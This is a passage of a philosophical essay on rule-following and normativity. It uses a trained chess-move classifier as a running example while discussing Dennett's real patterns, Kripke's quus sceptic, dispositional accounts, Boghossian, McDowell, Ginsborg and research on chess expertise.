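One difference between recognition and response is that recognition has a determinate object. We recognise a particular thing or feature, but we can equally well take a response as a response to any of several things. Suppose that during training the lamp lit when a king tried to cross an attacked square. It responded to the attack, to a certain arrangement of light in the camera and to an illegal move, since all three were present. Nothing in the response itself makes one of these its object rather than the others.

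The other reason is that recognition can be mistaken, while "a response is just whatever response it is to whatever is there". If the player takes the bishop on b7 for a queen, she has misrecognised it. Haugeland thinks the two reasons depend on each other. She can be wrong only if there is something definite she was supposed to recognise, and it is definite because of its role in determining whether she was right.

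Adams and Maher illustrate the point about mistakes with a fossil. The size and shape of a fossilised *Megalosaurus* thigh bone depend on the size and shape of the original bone, so the fossil carries information about the original. But the fossil can't be mistaken about the bone. If a palaeontologist takes some of the surrounding rock to be part of the fossil and concludes that the animal was bigger than it was, the mistake is the palaeontologist's.

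Perhaps a more sophisticated response would count as representational. As someone walks round a square table, the image on her retina keeps changing shape, yet she goes on seeing one square table. She does so because "constancy mechanisms" in her visual system discount unlikely causes of the image, such as a table that changes shape as people walk past. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that any sensory system with such mechanisms can perceive accurately or inaccurately. Adams and Maher reply that the mechanisms don't differ enough from simpler responses for only the mechanisms to be representational.

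The sorter suggests why. If engineers added a mechanism that identifies a bishop from any angle and in any light, we could rule out that the lamp responds merely to an arrangement of light in the camera, which would be some progress. But an attack on a square near the rook and an illegal castling are both on the board, so detecting the pieces more reliably doesn't help us decide which of the two the lamp responds to.

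### Whether compression is enough

Compression lets the sorter handle new positions, which a mere list of positions cannot do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Dennett's criterion to contrast a lookup table, which records every detail, with a description that exploits stable regularities and can therefore predict new cases. The sorter's settings are a description of the second kind.

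A system can find patterns in chess games while knowing nothing about chess. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers the objection that a program for making .zip files compresses text without understanding it. It replies that the program does find real patterns, in repeated strings and common symbols, but has not identified what the text is about. If such a program compressed the scores of a million games, in one of which a player castled out of check, it could exploit how common the castling symbol is. The illegal castling would take up no more space than a legal one, because the patterns the program uses have nothing to do with legality.

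If we defined the sorter's object as whatever gives the shortest description of the labels, the choice between the two castling rules would depend on how often castling with the rook under attack appears in the data. That frequency has no bearing on whether the move is legal. Suppose that in some coding scheme the exact rule takes 30 bits more to state than the shortcut, and each exception takes 15 bits to record. If the training games include one castling with the rook under attack, correctly labelled as legal, the shortcut plus its exception is 15 bits shorter than the exact rule. With two such castlings the descriptions are the same length, and with three the exact rule is shorter.

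In 2021 the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a different test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern rather than on how far the pattern shortens the data. If a short program can do the interpreting, the system instantiates the pattern well. The ringing phone does badly on this test, because a program that turned its rings into chess moves would already have to contain the whole game. We can also apply the test to the sorter's internal settings, not just its verdicts. If its settings correspond simply to "an enemy piece attacks a square from king to rook", the sorter instantiates that pattern.

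So Millhouse's criterion may well identify what the sorter is doing, but it doesn't set a standard that the sorter could fail to meet. For example, the chess computer with the worn contact accepts castling out of check, but the shortest faithful interpretation of that machine is presumably that it flawlessly applies a variant of the rules.

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, a chapter in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, which Millhouse co-edited, McAllister (2026) argues that there is no way to separate real patterns from unreal ones, so we should accept them all. He starts from the fact that we can write any set of measurements as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder, which we call noise. Oceanographers do this several times with a single set of sea levels, finding each new pattern in what they treated as noise for the one before. One pattern is a bulge caused by the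 Earth's rotation, which puts the sea about 20 kilometres further out at the equator than at the poles. Another is a set of hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. A third includes a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

McAllister then argues against the idea that real patterns are the ones that compress the data. Suppose a real cause produces pattern P, and P compresses some measurements better than a bogus pattern Q does. We could keep the cause and change everything else that affects the measurements until Q compressed them better. P would still have the same cause, but by the compression test Q would now be the real pattern. McAllister thinks prediction also fails as a test, because every pattern turns up in new data with some amount of noise, and any limit on how much to allow would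 be arbitrary.

These are good reasons to doubt that compression tracks causes, but they don't show that every pattern is real. McAllister argues that since the world causes the whole of each measurement, something in the world must cause each part of it. But we can write a profit of £5 as £1,000 minus £995 even if nothing brought in £1,000. Dennett's defenders could also adopt a looser test. *Everett and Structure*, a paper on quantum mechanics, restates his criterion in terms of how well theories that include a pattern explain and predict. By that test, an engineer explaining the lamp has good reason to mention attacked squares, and an arbiter explaining a penalty has good reason to mention illegality. The correlate and the standard both qualify as real whether we accept all patterns or only useful ones, so their reality can't determine which of them is the sorter's proper object.

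A pattern also doesn't make its exceptions errors. Dennett put the noise into frame D on purpose, so the stray dots in it are not misprints. Averbakh's objection to Purdy's castling was a mistake and an exception to the way grandmasters usually judge such positions, but being an exception did not make it a mistake. If most players had shared his misunderstanding, the correct verdicts would have been the exceptions.

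Dennett has a reply in the case of beliefs. Interpreting Ella as having beliefs at all means treating her as broadly rational, which rules out some interpretations. If she shoots herself, and someone can defend his account of her only by claiming that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, we can reject the account. So interpreting her does involve a standard, namely rationality. But we would have to bring that standard to the data, because a short description of her behaviour need not make her rational. This looks like Haugeland's point again, with Ella's beliefs in place of the letters and rationality in place of the word.

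In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree on everything a certain machine will do but interpret it as two different computers. On both interpretations the machine sometimes makes errors, but the two people disagree about when. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which computer it really is. That seems right if their only evidence is the machine's behaviour.

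## Why past behaviour does not settle which standard applies

Dennett's two interpreters had only a machine's behaviour to go on. A person can also tell us which rule she is following, but Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known reason to doubt that this helps.

### The pupil who adds two

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on command, and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. Given the order "+2", the pupil correctly writes the even numbers. Then the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she protests, he replies that he went on in the same way. He seems to naturally understand the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000 and so on".

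The teacher gains nothing by pointing to the earlier part of the series, because it fits both rules. She could state her rule more fully, as "always write the next number but one", but she and the pupil disagree about what that sentence requires at each step. He may understand "next but one" in a way that takes him from 1,000 to 1,004, and he may misunderstand any further explanation too. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

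If people must interpret a rule before they can apply it, and each interpretation is another rule, they can never apply any rule. Wittgenstein's paradox is that no rule could determine what to do, because any course of action accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there is neither accord nor conflict. The player who castles on a Tuesday accords with many rules, but we might still hope to find out which one she is following. The paradox goes further, because the pupil and the teacher have already agreed on the words "add 2", and those words do not settle whether 1,004 is correct.

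Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), calls the view that whatever is correct or incorrect is so because of an explicit rule "regulism". The regress is an objection to regulism because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so a regulist needs another rule for applying it, and another for applying that. Wittgenstein blamed the paradox on a misunderstanding and concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. John McDowell and Hannah Ginsborg have since developed this idea in different ways.

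### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turned the paradox into a challenge about a single sum. Suppose that Ann has never added a number as large as 57. (The real limit is much higher for most people, but everyone has one.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps, he says, she has always meant "quus" by it:

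x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

For 56 and 56, addition and quus both give 112. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125, but quus gives 5, because the numbers are not both less than 57. Every sum Ann has ever done fits both functions.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, is true whatever anybody means by "+". He doubts that Ann's sign stood for addition. He assumes that she has a perfect memory and full knowledge of her past behaviour and states of mind, so if she still can't find anything that made her mean addition, he concludes that there was nothing to find. He asks about the past only because he and Ann must understand each other's present words to have the conversation, but if nothing settled what she meant then, the same is true of what she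 means now.

Suppose we ask Ann for only the last digit of the answer to each of ten sums she has never done. Each sum has ten possible last digits, so 10^10, or ten billion, rules fit her record equally well, each giving a different set of answers to those ten sums. Only one of them agrees with addition every time, while 90 disagree with it exactly once. Each sum she then does eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining rules, but there are infinitely many sums she hasn't done, and any ten of them leave ten billion possibilities again. The sorter has only two possible verdicts for each position, so ten untried positions leave 2^10, or 1,024, rules that fit its record.

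The sceptic can question which standard Ann was following even if she learned a method and not just a list of examples. Suppose she adds two numbers by counting out a heap of marbles for each, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap by combining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, lists the school method of adding in columns and carrying as another candidate. The sceptic can reinterpret "carry" in the same way, doing deliberately what the pupil does unintentionally.

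### What a person is disposed to say

So far Ann has appealed only to what she did and thought. She could also appeal to the fact that she would have answered 125 if someone had asked her yesterday. Philosophers call facts like this dispositions. A glass, for example, is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. On the dispositional account, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum, so Ann didn't mean quus, because she was never disposed to answer 5. This answer is better than the one about marbles, but Kripke raises three objections to it.

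One problem is that Ann's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer about them. The sceptic can therefore define a function that matches addition for all the numbers she is disposed to add and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit both functions. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that the same problem arises outside arithmetic. If Ann means horse by "horse", the word applies correctly to horses in Imperial Armenia and on Alpha Centauri, though she will never be in a position to apply it to most of them.

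People can also be disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and got the sum wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he must mean some other function, for which 28 is the right answer. The dispositional account therefore has trouble with any mistake that someone makes consistently. On that account, if Averbakh had always been disposed to object when a rook crossed an attacked square, he would have been right about the game he called "chess". The sorter would be right about castling too, since it is disposed to apply its shortcut.

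Kripke's third objection would apply even if Ann were disposed to add every pair of numbers correctly. Her disposition is a fact about what she will say, but if she means addition, she should say 125 even if she is tired and says something else. Kripke wrote that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive", and that almost all the objections to the dispositional account come down to this one.

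Brandom uses "regularism" for the view that norms are just regularities in what people do, or are disposed to do. He objects that any finite stretch of behaviour displays many regularities, so someone has to choose one before a departure from it can count as a mistake. If the right regularity is the one the person has in mind, and having it in mind means having stated a rule to herself, this is regulism again, and the sceptic will ask how she interprets the rule.

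### Machines and malfunctions

A calculating machine may do no better than Ann, even though its workings are open to inspection and it can't be confused about what it means. Wittgenstein noticed that we often talk as if all of a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts could bend, break off or melt. Kripke developed this thought in a long footnote and in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his argument from a transcript. Kripke is arguing against functionalism, one version of which holds that the mind is to the brain roughly as a program is to the computer that runs it.

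Kripke asks what makes it true that a machine is multiplying. The answer can't be that it gives the product of any two numbers. As Kripke explained in his lecture, a device with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any size but can't multiply them. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and could do it, but it is an abstract program, and any physical device that runs it will occasionally go wrong and eventually break down. So the outputs of a real machine also fit what Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe.

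Kripke argues that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on which program it is supposed to be running, and Burgess considers this the most important point in the whole discussion. Malfunctioning is a failure to do what the machine is supposed to do, not a physical property like weighing two kilograms. A machine that gives zero for two enormous numbers has malfunctioned as a multiplier but worked perfectly as a nultiplier. We therefore can't show that it is a multiplier by saying that it would have given the product of even the largest numbers if it had not malfunctioned. We rarely notice that malfunction depends on the intended program, because we usually know what the designers intended. If the machine had fallen from the sky, we could not say whether it had malfunctioned until we had decided which program it embodied.

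Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applied the argument to a computer working out 68 + 57. Several of his readers objected that anyone who understood the circuits could open the machine and see whether it was adding. They have a point, because unless something breaks, the wiring settles what the machine will do with numbers nobody has tried. If it contained a special circuit for numbers of 57 and above, an engineer would find it.

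Other readers gave good reasons to think this is not enough. One pointed out that, strictly speaking, an ordinary processor does not add, because its registers can overflow. If a 32-bit register holds 4,294,967,295 and the processor adds 1, the register goes back to 0. Judging by the wiring alone, we should say that the chip performs, without error, a kind of arithmetic that wraps around. If we say instead that it adds but has a limited range, we are relying on what we know the chip is for. Another reader asked which voltage stands for 1. A component whose output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high computes "or" if high stands for 1, but "and" if high stands for 0.

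In more recent work on computing, whether a machine has gone wrong still depends on what it is for. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that what people call miscomputation is always either a hardware problem or a programming error. That may be a better classification, but the worn contact in the chess computer is a hardware problem only if the computer was supposed to forbid castling out of check. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the abstraction used to analyse it.

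### Idealised dispositions, simplicity and naturalness

Defenders of the dispositional account often reply that Ann would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions. Kripke objects that if these conditions include a vastly bigger brain and a vastly longer life, we have no idea what she would say. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. If we also stipulate that she would carry out her intentions, we are assuming that she intends to add, which is what the sceptic doubts.

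Simon Blackburn argued in 1984 that a finite person, like an ordinary object, can have dispositions that cover endlessly many situations. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replied in 2015 that the glass could break there without becoming a different sort of thing, whereas Ann might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't say that she therefore has the potential to be world champion. Boghossian's objection seems stronger, because what Ann would do with a larger brain depends mostly on how we imagine enlarging it.

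Jared Warren (2020) specifies the conditions without mentioning meaning or intention. They are normal conditions, in which Ann is not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. On his account, she means addition if, in such conditions, she almost always gives the sum, and the proportion of other answers falls towards zero as she does more sums. This handles occasional slips well. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Ann might meet these conditions but mean some other function and be answering wrongly, and that only a condition about meaning could exclude this. Warren could fairly answer that this is impossible on his account, because meaning addition consists in having this disposition. Smith is a harder case for him, because Smith is sober and well rested and still answers 28.

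Even if Smith would withdraw his answer when shown how to carry, that would not settle which function he meant. He might also withdraw a correct answer if a confident teacher told him it was wrong. We would already need to know which function he meant in order to say which of these corrections reveals it.

Another reply is that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact about whether Ann means addition or quus. Besides, Ann doesn't work out what she means by looking for the simplest theory of her past answers. And with constitutive standards, the simplest rule that fits the record may be the wrong one, as the sorter's shortcut was.

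David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. Suppose something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date and blue from then on. Everything we have said so far about green things fits both properties, but Lewis holds that green is more natural and so a more eligible meaning for the word "green". Likewise, someone who adds large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Kripke's reply to the appeal to simplicity doesn't work here, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what makes it true that Ann means addition, not just as evidence for it. If naturalness could also outweigh a few answers that don't fit addition, Smith might mean addition but be bad at it.

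Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both functions on numbers and the properties that make objects alike. Critics also complain that Lewis gives the speaker too small a part in determining what she means, and makes it mysterious how she knows what she means without investigating which properties are natural. Another difficulty is that nothing in nature favours the actual castling rule in chess over a variant in which the rook must also avoid attacked squares. The variant may even be more natural, since it treats both pieces alike. If Averbakh meant to play by the official rules, whatever they were, then his deference to those rules explains his mistake, and naturalness does not. So Lewis's proposal may well exclude wild alternatives like quus, but it is much less help with standards that people invented and could have invented differently.

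Boghossian concludes that there are facts about meaning, but that we cannot explain them in other terms. Kripke thought this view might be irrefutable but called it "desperate", because it leaves it a mystery how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many cases. The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein appeals instead to Ann's agreement with her community.

### Whether correct use implies an "ought"

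Kripke's third objection assumes that meaning something by a word has consequences for how one ought to use it. Anandi Hattiangadi denies this, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. They accept that if "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else. But they hold that this is only a condition that some uses meet and others don't. A post office may sort parcels by whether they weigh more than two kilograms without implying that the heavier ones ought to be lighter.

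Lying shows why one might separate using a word correctly from using it as one ought. Suppose Ann's friend has fled in a green car, and to protect him she tells the man chasing him that the car was red. She has applied "red" incorrectly, and the lie works only because the word keeps its usual meaning. Yet she may have done just what she ought to have done. If she ought normally to call green cars green, that could be because she normally has reason to tell the truth, not because of anything about the word.

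Boghossian described the normativity of meaning as "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss can accept that fact, though they would question calling it "normativity". Daniel Whiting defends the stronger claim that meaning creates an obligation not to apply words incorrectly, though other considerations can override it. This is consistent with Ann's case, where loyalty to her friend might override the obligation, but it is hard to tell whether the obligation was overridden or never existed.

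Kripke's objections about finite dispositions and about error survive this challenge, because they need only a distinction between correct and incorrect answers. Even if "correct" implies no obligation, the dispositional account must explain why 28 is incorrect when Smith gives it, and why 125 and not 5 would be correct for sums beyond Ann's reach. The third objection is weaker, because if meaning creates no obligations, the dispositional account is not at fault for leaving them out. Boghossian can still point out that we can't infer the correct use of a word from someone's disposition to use it, since people can be disposed to use words incorrectly, but this repeats the objection about error.

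Whether anyone is obliged to follow a constitutive standard matters little here. An account of chess can leave open whether a player who castles out of check ought to have moved differently, but it must explain why the Laws of chess, rather than her own habits, make the move illegal.

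## What it takes for a person to be guided by a standard

Suppose the Laws of Chess apply both to a player who knows them and to a novice who copies his moves from the next board. Only the first moves as she does because the Laws require it, and it is hard to say what that "because" involves.

### Acting on a rule one has accepted

*Epistemic Rules* (Boghossian 2008) distinguishes following a rule from acting in accordance with it. Suppose Boghossian has adopted the rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives, and he answers one immediately. He is following the rule only if his own acceptance of it is his reason for replying. If a malicious scientist who accepted the rule had programmed Boghossian's brain to answer emails at once, the rule would help to explain his reply, but he would not be following it.

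Boghossian gives four conditions for following a rule. The person has in some sense accepted the rule. Relative to that acceptance, she acts correctly if she does what the rule calls for. Her acceptance explains her action, and it also "rationalises" the action, meaning that it makes sense of it as something done for a reason. A bad rule can rationalise an action without justifying it, as when a gambler bets his house on black because there has been a long run of reds. In Boghossian's view, a calculator that adds meets every condition except the last, since it does not act for reasons.

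By these conditions the novice is following a rule, but the rule is "copy the next board". A standard can also apply to people who are not following any rule. Boghossian's example is Nora, who has a hunch that the next number at roulette will be 36 and bets all her money on it. Her belief is irrational because she has no evidence for it, although she wasn't trying to follow any rule.

### Achilles and the tortoise

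The obvious account of guidance is that the player has the rule in mind and works out what it requires. For example, a king may not castle across an attacked square, the bishop attacks f1, and the king would cross f1, so this castling is illegal. The trouble with this account starts at the inference from those premises to the conclusion.

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in which Achilles and a tortoise discuss an argument based on Euclid:

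A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. Those two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still wants to know why he must accept Z. Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing down premises. Each new premise states a rule for inferring Z, but the tortoise never uses any of these rules, and adding another premise cannot make him use one.

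Boghossian takes Carroll's puzzle to be about how we can justify our rules of inference. He thinks there is a more basic problem about how anyone can follow such a rule at all, even a bad one. Suppose that accepting a rule consists in having an intention, or some other mental state, whose content is the rule. The argument then goes as follows:

1. To act on the email rule, Boghossian must notice that an email has just arrived and conclude that he should answer it.
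2. This is an inference from "if C, do A" and "C" to "do A".
3. To make an inference is to follow a rule, in this case a rule for getting from premises like these to a conclusion like this.
4. Following that rule must also consist in acting on an intention that has the rule as its content, so he has to infer what the second rule requires of him here.
5. That inference follows a rule too, and so on, so he never gets round to answering the email.

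Unlike Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations, this one arises even if everyone agrees on what the rule means.

Boghossian thinks the most plausible solution is to deny that accepting a rule always consists in having a mental state that represents it. Some rule-following must be what Wittgenstein called "blind". Perhaps the player accepts the castling rule by being disposed to judge as it requires. A disposition can operate without inference, as a glass's fragility does.

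But Boghossian rejects this too, partly for Kripke's reasons and partly because nothing can explain or rationalise itself. If the player accepts the castling rule, that explains why she is disposed to call this move illegal, so her acceptance can't be the disposition itself. One could reply that a general disposition explains a particular one, as a glass's fragility explains why it would break if struck on the rim. That seems right, but the general disposition doesn't rationalise the particular one, since "I always say that" is not a reason for calling a move illegal.

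Putting the rule in the player's brain instead of her conscious mind doesn't help either. If her brain represents the rule, something in it must still infer what the rule requires. If it has only a mechanism that produces the right verdicts, Kripke's objections about error and finite dispositions apply again. A conventional chess program shows how a regress like this can stop in practice. It stores rules about how the pieces move, but the processor applies them without looking up a rule for applying rules. So the regress need not prevent anyone from playing chess, but it seems to stop at something that merely responds, as the sorter does.

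The remaining option is to treat rule-following as basic. On this view, a general rule would be the player's reason for her verdict, with no inference in between, and we could not explain this in other terms. Boghossian says it is not obvious that we can make sense of the idea.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

John McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein seems to make sense of how a person can be guided by a standard. According to *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg, 2020), McDowell thinks the paradox about the pupil who adds two depends on a mistaken picture of the mind, in which I have only the words "add 2" in mind and must interpret them before I know what to write. On his view, someone who understands the words has in mind something that already means add 2, and only writing 1,002 after 1,000 accords with that.

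McDowell thinks we overlook this when we try to look at a practice "sideways on", from outside it. An outsider sees only marks on paper, which fit any number of rules. Participants can see which rule someone is following without inferring it from the marks. This might also stop Boghossian's regress, provided that grasping a rule includes being able to see what it requires in a particular case.

A common complaint about McDowell's account is that it names the ability without explaining it. If we ask how a chess player can see that castling is illegal, it is true that she has grasped the rule, as participants in chess do, but we already knew that. McDowell can reply that it is a mistake to demand a deeper explanation, because doing so means looking at the practice from outside, where its rules cannot be seen.

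That reply is reasonable for adults, but every participant was once a child who did not yet take part. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* points out that if we cannot explain having concepts in terms of anything simpler, it is hard to describe how a child goes from having none to having some. Ginsborg notes that Wittgenstein's pupil is at this stage. The teacher first guides his hand as he copies the numerals from 0 to 9, then draws his attention to how they recur in the units and the tens, and only later introduces orders such as "+2". The pupil cannot be applying a rule he has already grasped, because he comes to grasp it by continuing the series.

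### Primitive normativity

Ginsborg's own proposal, in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), begins with a child who has learned to count by twos the way other children learn to count by ones, by listening and joining in. She may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" But when she gets to 40, she confidently says "42". If we ask whether she should have said "43", she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. She takes her answer to be appropriate to what she has said so far, but not because it conforms to some rule she knows. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness "primitive normativity".

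We can compare the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when its trainer shows it something green. All the objects in its training may also have been opaque and inedible, but a typical parrot will go on to say "green" for a translucent green cup or a green apple. Parrots naturally respond to the training this way, and Ginsborg thinks that the child's "42" has the same sort of natural explanation. But unlike the parrot, which only responds differentially, the child also takes what she says to fit.

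Ginsborg then uses this to answer Kripke's sceptic. Ann means addition by "+" if she is disposed to give the sum and, whenever she does, takes it to be appropriate given how she has used "+" before. If she forgets to carry and answers 115 when asked for 68 + 57, she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make 115 a mistake and not just an unusual response.

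One worry is that the same attitude could accompany any disposition. Another child might say "43" after "40" and be just as sure that it fits. Ginsborg replies that the two cases differ because 42 is appropriate and 43 is not. We have no rule or neutral principle that proves this, but she thinks our intuition about the case outweighs the theoretical thought that both children have an equal claim. She also accepts that someone could be disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57 and to regard that as appropriate. That person would mean quaddition, and 5 would be correct given that meaning, although 125 would still be the primitively appropriate answer.

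So a person's disposition, rather than the attitude, mostly settles what she means. The attitude makes it possible to call her answers correct or mistaken. This leaves a problem with Smith, who always forgets to carry and may feel that his answers fit. Ginsborg assumes that defenders of dispositions can deal with such cases in some other way. She also limits her account to meanings that people can pick up in the way children normally acquire a first language, and excludes those that someone has to stipulate. Castling is presumably excluded, because nobody who had watched kings and rooks move only separately would feel that castling came next.

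The sceptic could also ask what the child means by "appropriate". Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, questions whether the account avoids the sceptic's regress. If the child had to learn how to go on with the word "appropriate" before she could find anything appropriate, she could never start. In her later paper, Ginsborg replies that "right" and "wrong" are not like "red" or "same" in this respect. A teacher says "That's right" with an encouraging tone or gesture, or says "No!" and holds the pupil back. A child doesn't have to learn what these signs mean, just as she doesn't have to learn which way to look when someone points.

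Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, doubts that past use can do what Ginsborg needs it to do. Hardly anyone remembers more than a fraction of the sums they have done or seen, and no two people have done the same ones, yet everyone ought to answer 125. Past use also contains mistakes. Suppose a child has counted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. If 42 should still come next, we must be ignoring the 15 because it breaks the rule for adding two, but Ginsborg's account was not supposed to rely on that rule. The problem about memory seems less serious than the one about mistakes, because a tune can sound unfinished to someone who couldn't write down the notes so far.

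Ginsborg's account faces a further difficulty about guidance, because she says that the child's sense that 42 is appropriate does not explain why the child says it. The child's natural disposition explains that, and she finds 42 appropriate because she is disposed to say it. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* objects that this wrongly denies that people's understanding of a word guides their use of it. If a feeling of fit makes no difference to the child's answer, it cannot make her a follower of the rule rather than someone whose answer merely accords with it. Ginsborg has described something that the child has and the parrot lacks, and a child may well need it before she can follow rules, but it does not yet show that she gives her answer because she takes it to be appropriate.

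### What strong chess players see

Strong chess players mostly see at once that a move is impossible. Like Ginsborg's child, they don't go through a rule first. William Chase and Herbert Simon measured an effect found by Adriaan de Groot, that experts remember real positions much better than random ones. In their 1973 experiment, a master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. With randomly placed pieces, the master had no advantage. Only three people took part. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled later studies in 1996 and found that stronger players do slightly better even on random boards, but the large difference on real positions has held up.

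The usual explanation is that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and a chess master's items are groups of pieces instead of single ones. Jenkin argues in *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness* that this grouping changes what masters see as well as what they remember. In eye-tracking studies, masters look at fewer points on the board than novices do and take in more at each glance. Masters also show more activity than novices in a brain area that people use to recognise faces. When masters play blindfold, tasks that require mental images make it harder for them to reconstruct the board, but verbal tasks do not.

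Remembering a position differs from judging a move, however, and many of the groups are just common formations, such as a castled king behind its pawns. A 2001 experiment by Eyal Reingold and colleagues comes closer to the sorter's job. They showed players a three-by-three board with a king and pieces that might be attacking it, and asked whether the king was in check. Experts looked at fewer points than weaker players did, and more of those points lay between the pieces. The experts seem to have taken in the relation between the pieces at once, without examining each piece in turn. The rules of chess define check, so the experts were making a skilled judgement by a constitutive standard, apparently through fast pattern recognition.

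The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that masters playing speed chess respond directly to the board and not to reasons. They have no experience of weighing reasons and can't fully explain their moves. Jenkin replies that people can act for reasons without experiencing themselves weighing them or being able to fully explain what they do. In a Raymond Chandler novel, the detective Philip Marlowe has a hunch that he should look for a woman called Velma. He can't say why, but his reason is that he has noticed the murderer was fixated on her. In the same way, Jenkin thinks, a master's visual system has stored what she once believed about the rules. If someone had taught her that bishops move sideways, she would now see different groups of pieces.

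That is probably true, but something similar is true of the sorter. If the clerk had believed that bishops move sideways, he or she would have applied different labels, and the lamp would have lit in different cases. Wilfrid Sellars argued that trained behaviour can occur because of a rule that only the trainers have in mind. Dependence on past instruction in the rules therefore can't distinguish the master from the sorter. It is more promising to ask what could still change her verdict today.

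### What else must be true of the expert

Her perception may not change at all. Jenkin points out that in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, one line still looks longer to people who know that they are equal. If a player has spent years thinking that a rook may not cross an attacked square when castling, castling that way may look wrong to her long after she learns that it is legal. We would not hold that against her as long as she stopped calling it illegal. So we require only that her verdicts not depend solely on how the board looks to her.

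Being guided by a standard involves being ready to withdraw a verdict for reasons that bear on whether the case meets the standard. Suppose a person says that White can't castle because the bishop attacks f1. She should change her mind if someone points out a pawn in the bishop's way, but not if a confident spectator tells her only that grandmasters never castle in such positions. A sorter that adjusts its settings to every new label doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of objection.

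She can make it because she can check her verdict against the rule. She asks in turn whether an enemy piece attacks e1, f1 or g1. She answers each question by looking, much as she reached the first verdict, and if someone challenges an answer, she can trace the bishop's diagonal with her finger. The best reply to the regress may be that the rule can guide her because she would check her verdict against it, even if she did not derive the verdict from it. The checking can end in steps that she takes blindly, provided that she could check each of them too if she had cause to doubt it.

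Boghossian would presumably say that a mere disposition to check does not rationalise anything. But the reason the player gives is that the bishop attacks f1 and a king may not cross an attacked square, not that she is disposed to check. She stands by the verdict for this reason, even if she reached the verdict at a glance, and she would give the verdict up if the reason turned out to be false.

Engineers could imitate much of this by connecting the sorter to a conventional chess program that worked through the rules and overruled the lamp whenever the two disagreed. The combined machine would ignore false labels and correct the lamp for the right sort of reason, but it could not correct a fault in the program itself. Averbakh was in a similar position in Adelaide. He had misunderstood the castling rule, not misread the board, so carefully checking each square against the rule as he understood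 it would have confirmed his mistake. To correct it, he had to be willing to accept that his understanding of the rule could be wrong.

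## Standards that come from biological function

Most animals could never reconsider a rule the way Averbakh had to, yet we say that a frog mistook a pellet for a fly. If the frog literally made a mistake, some standards apply to creatures that have no idea of them, and biology might explain where those standards come from.

### Why causes leave no room for error

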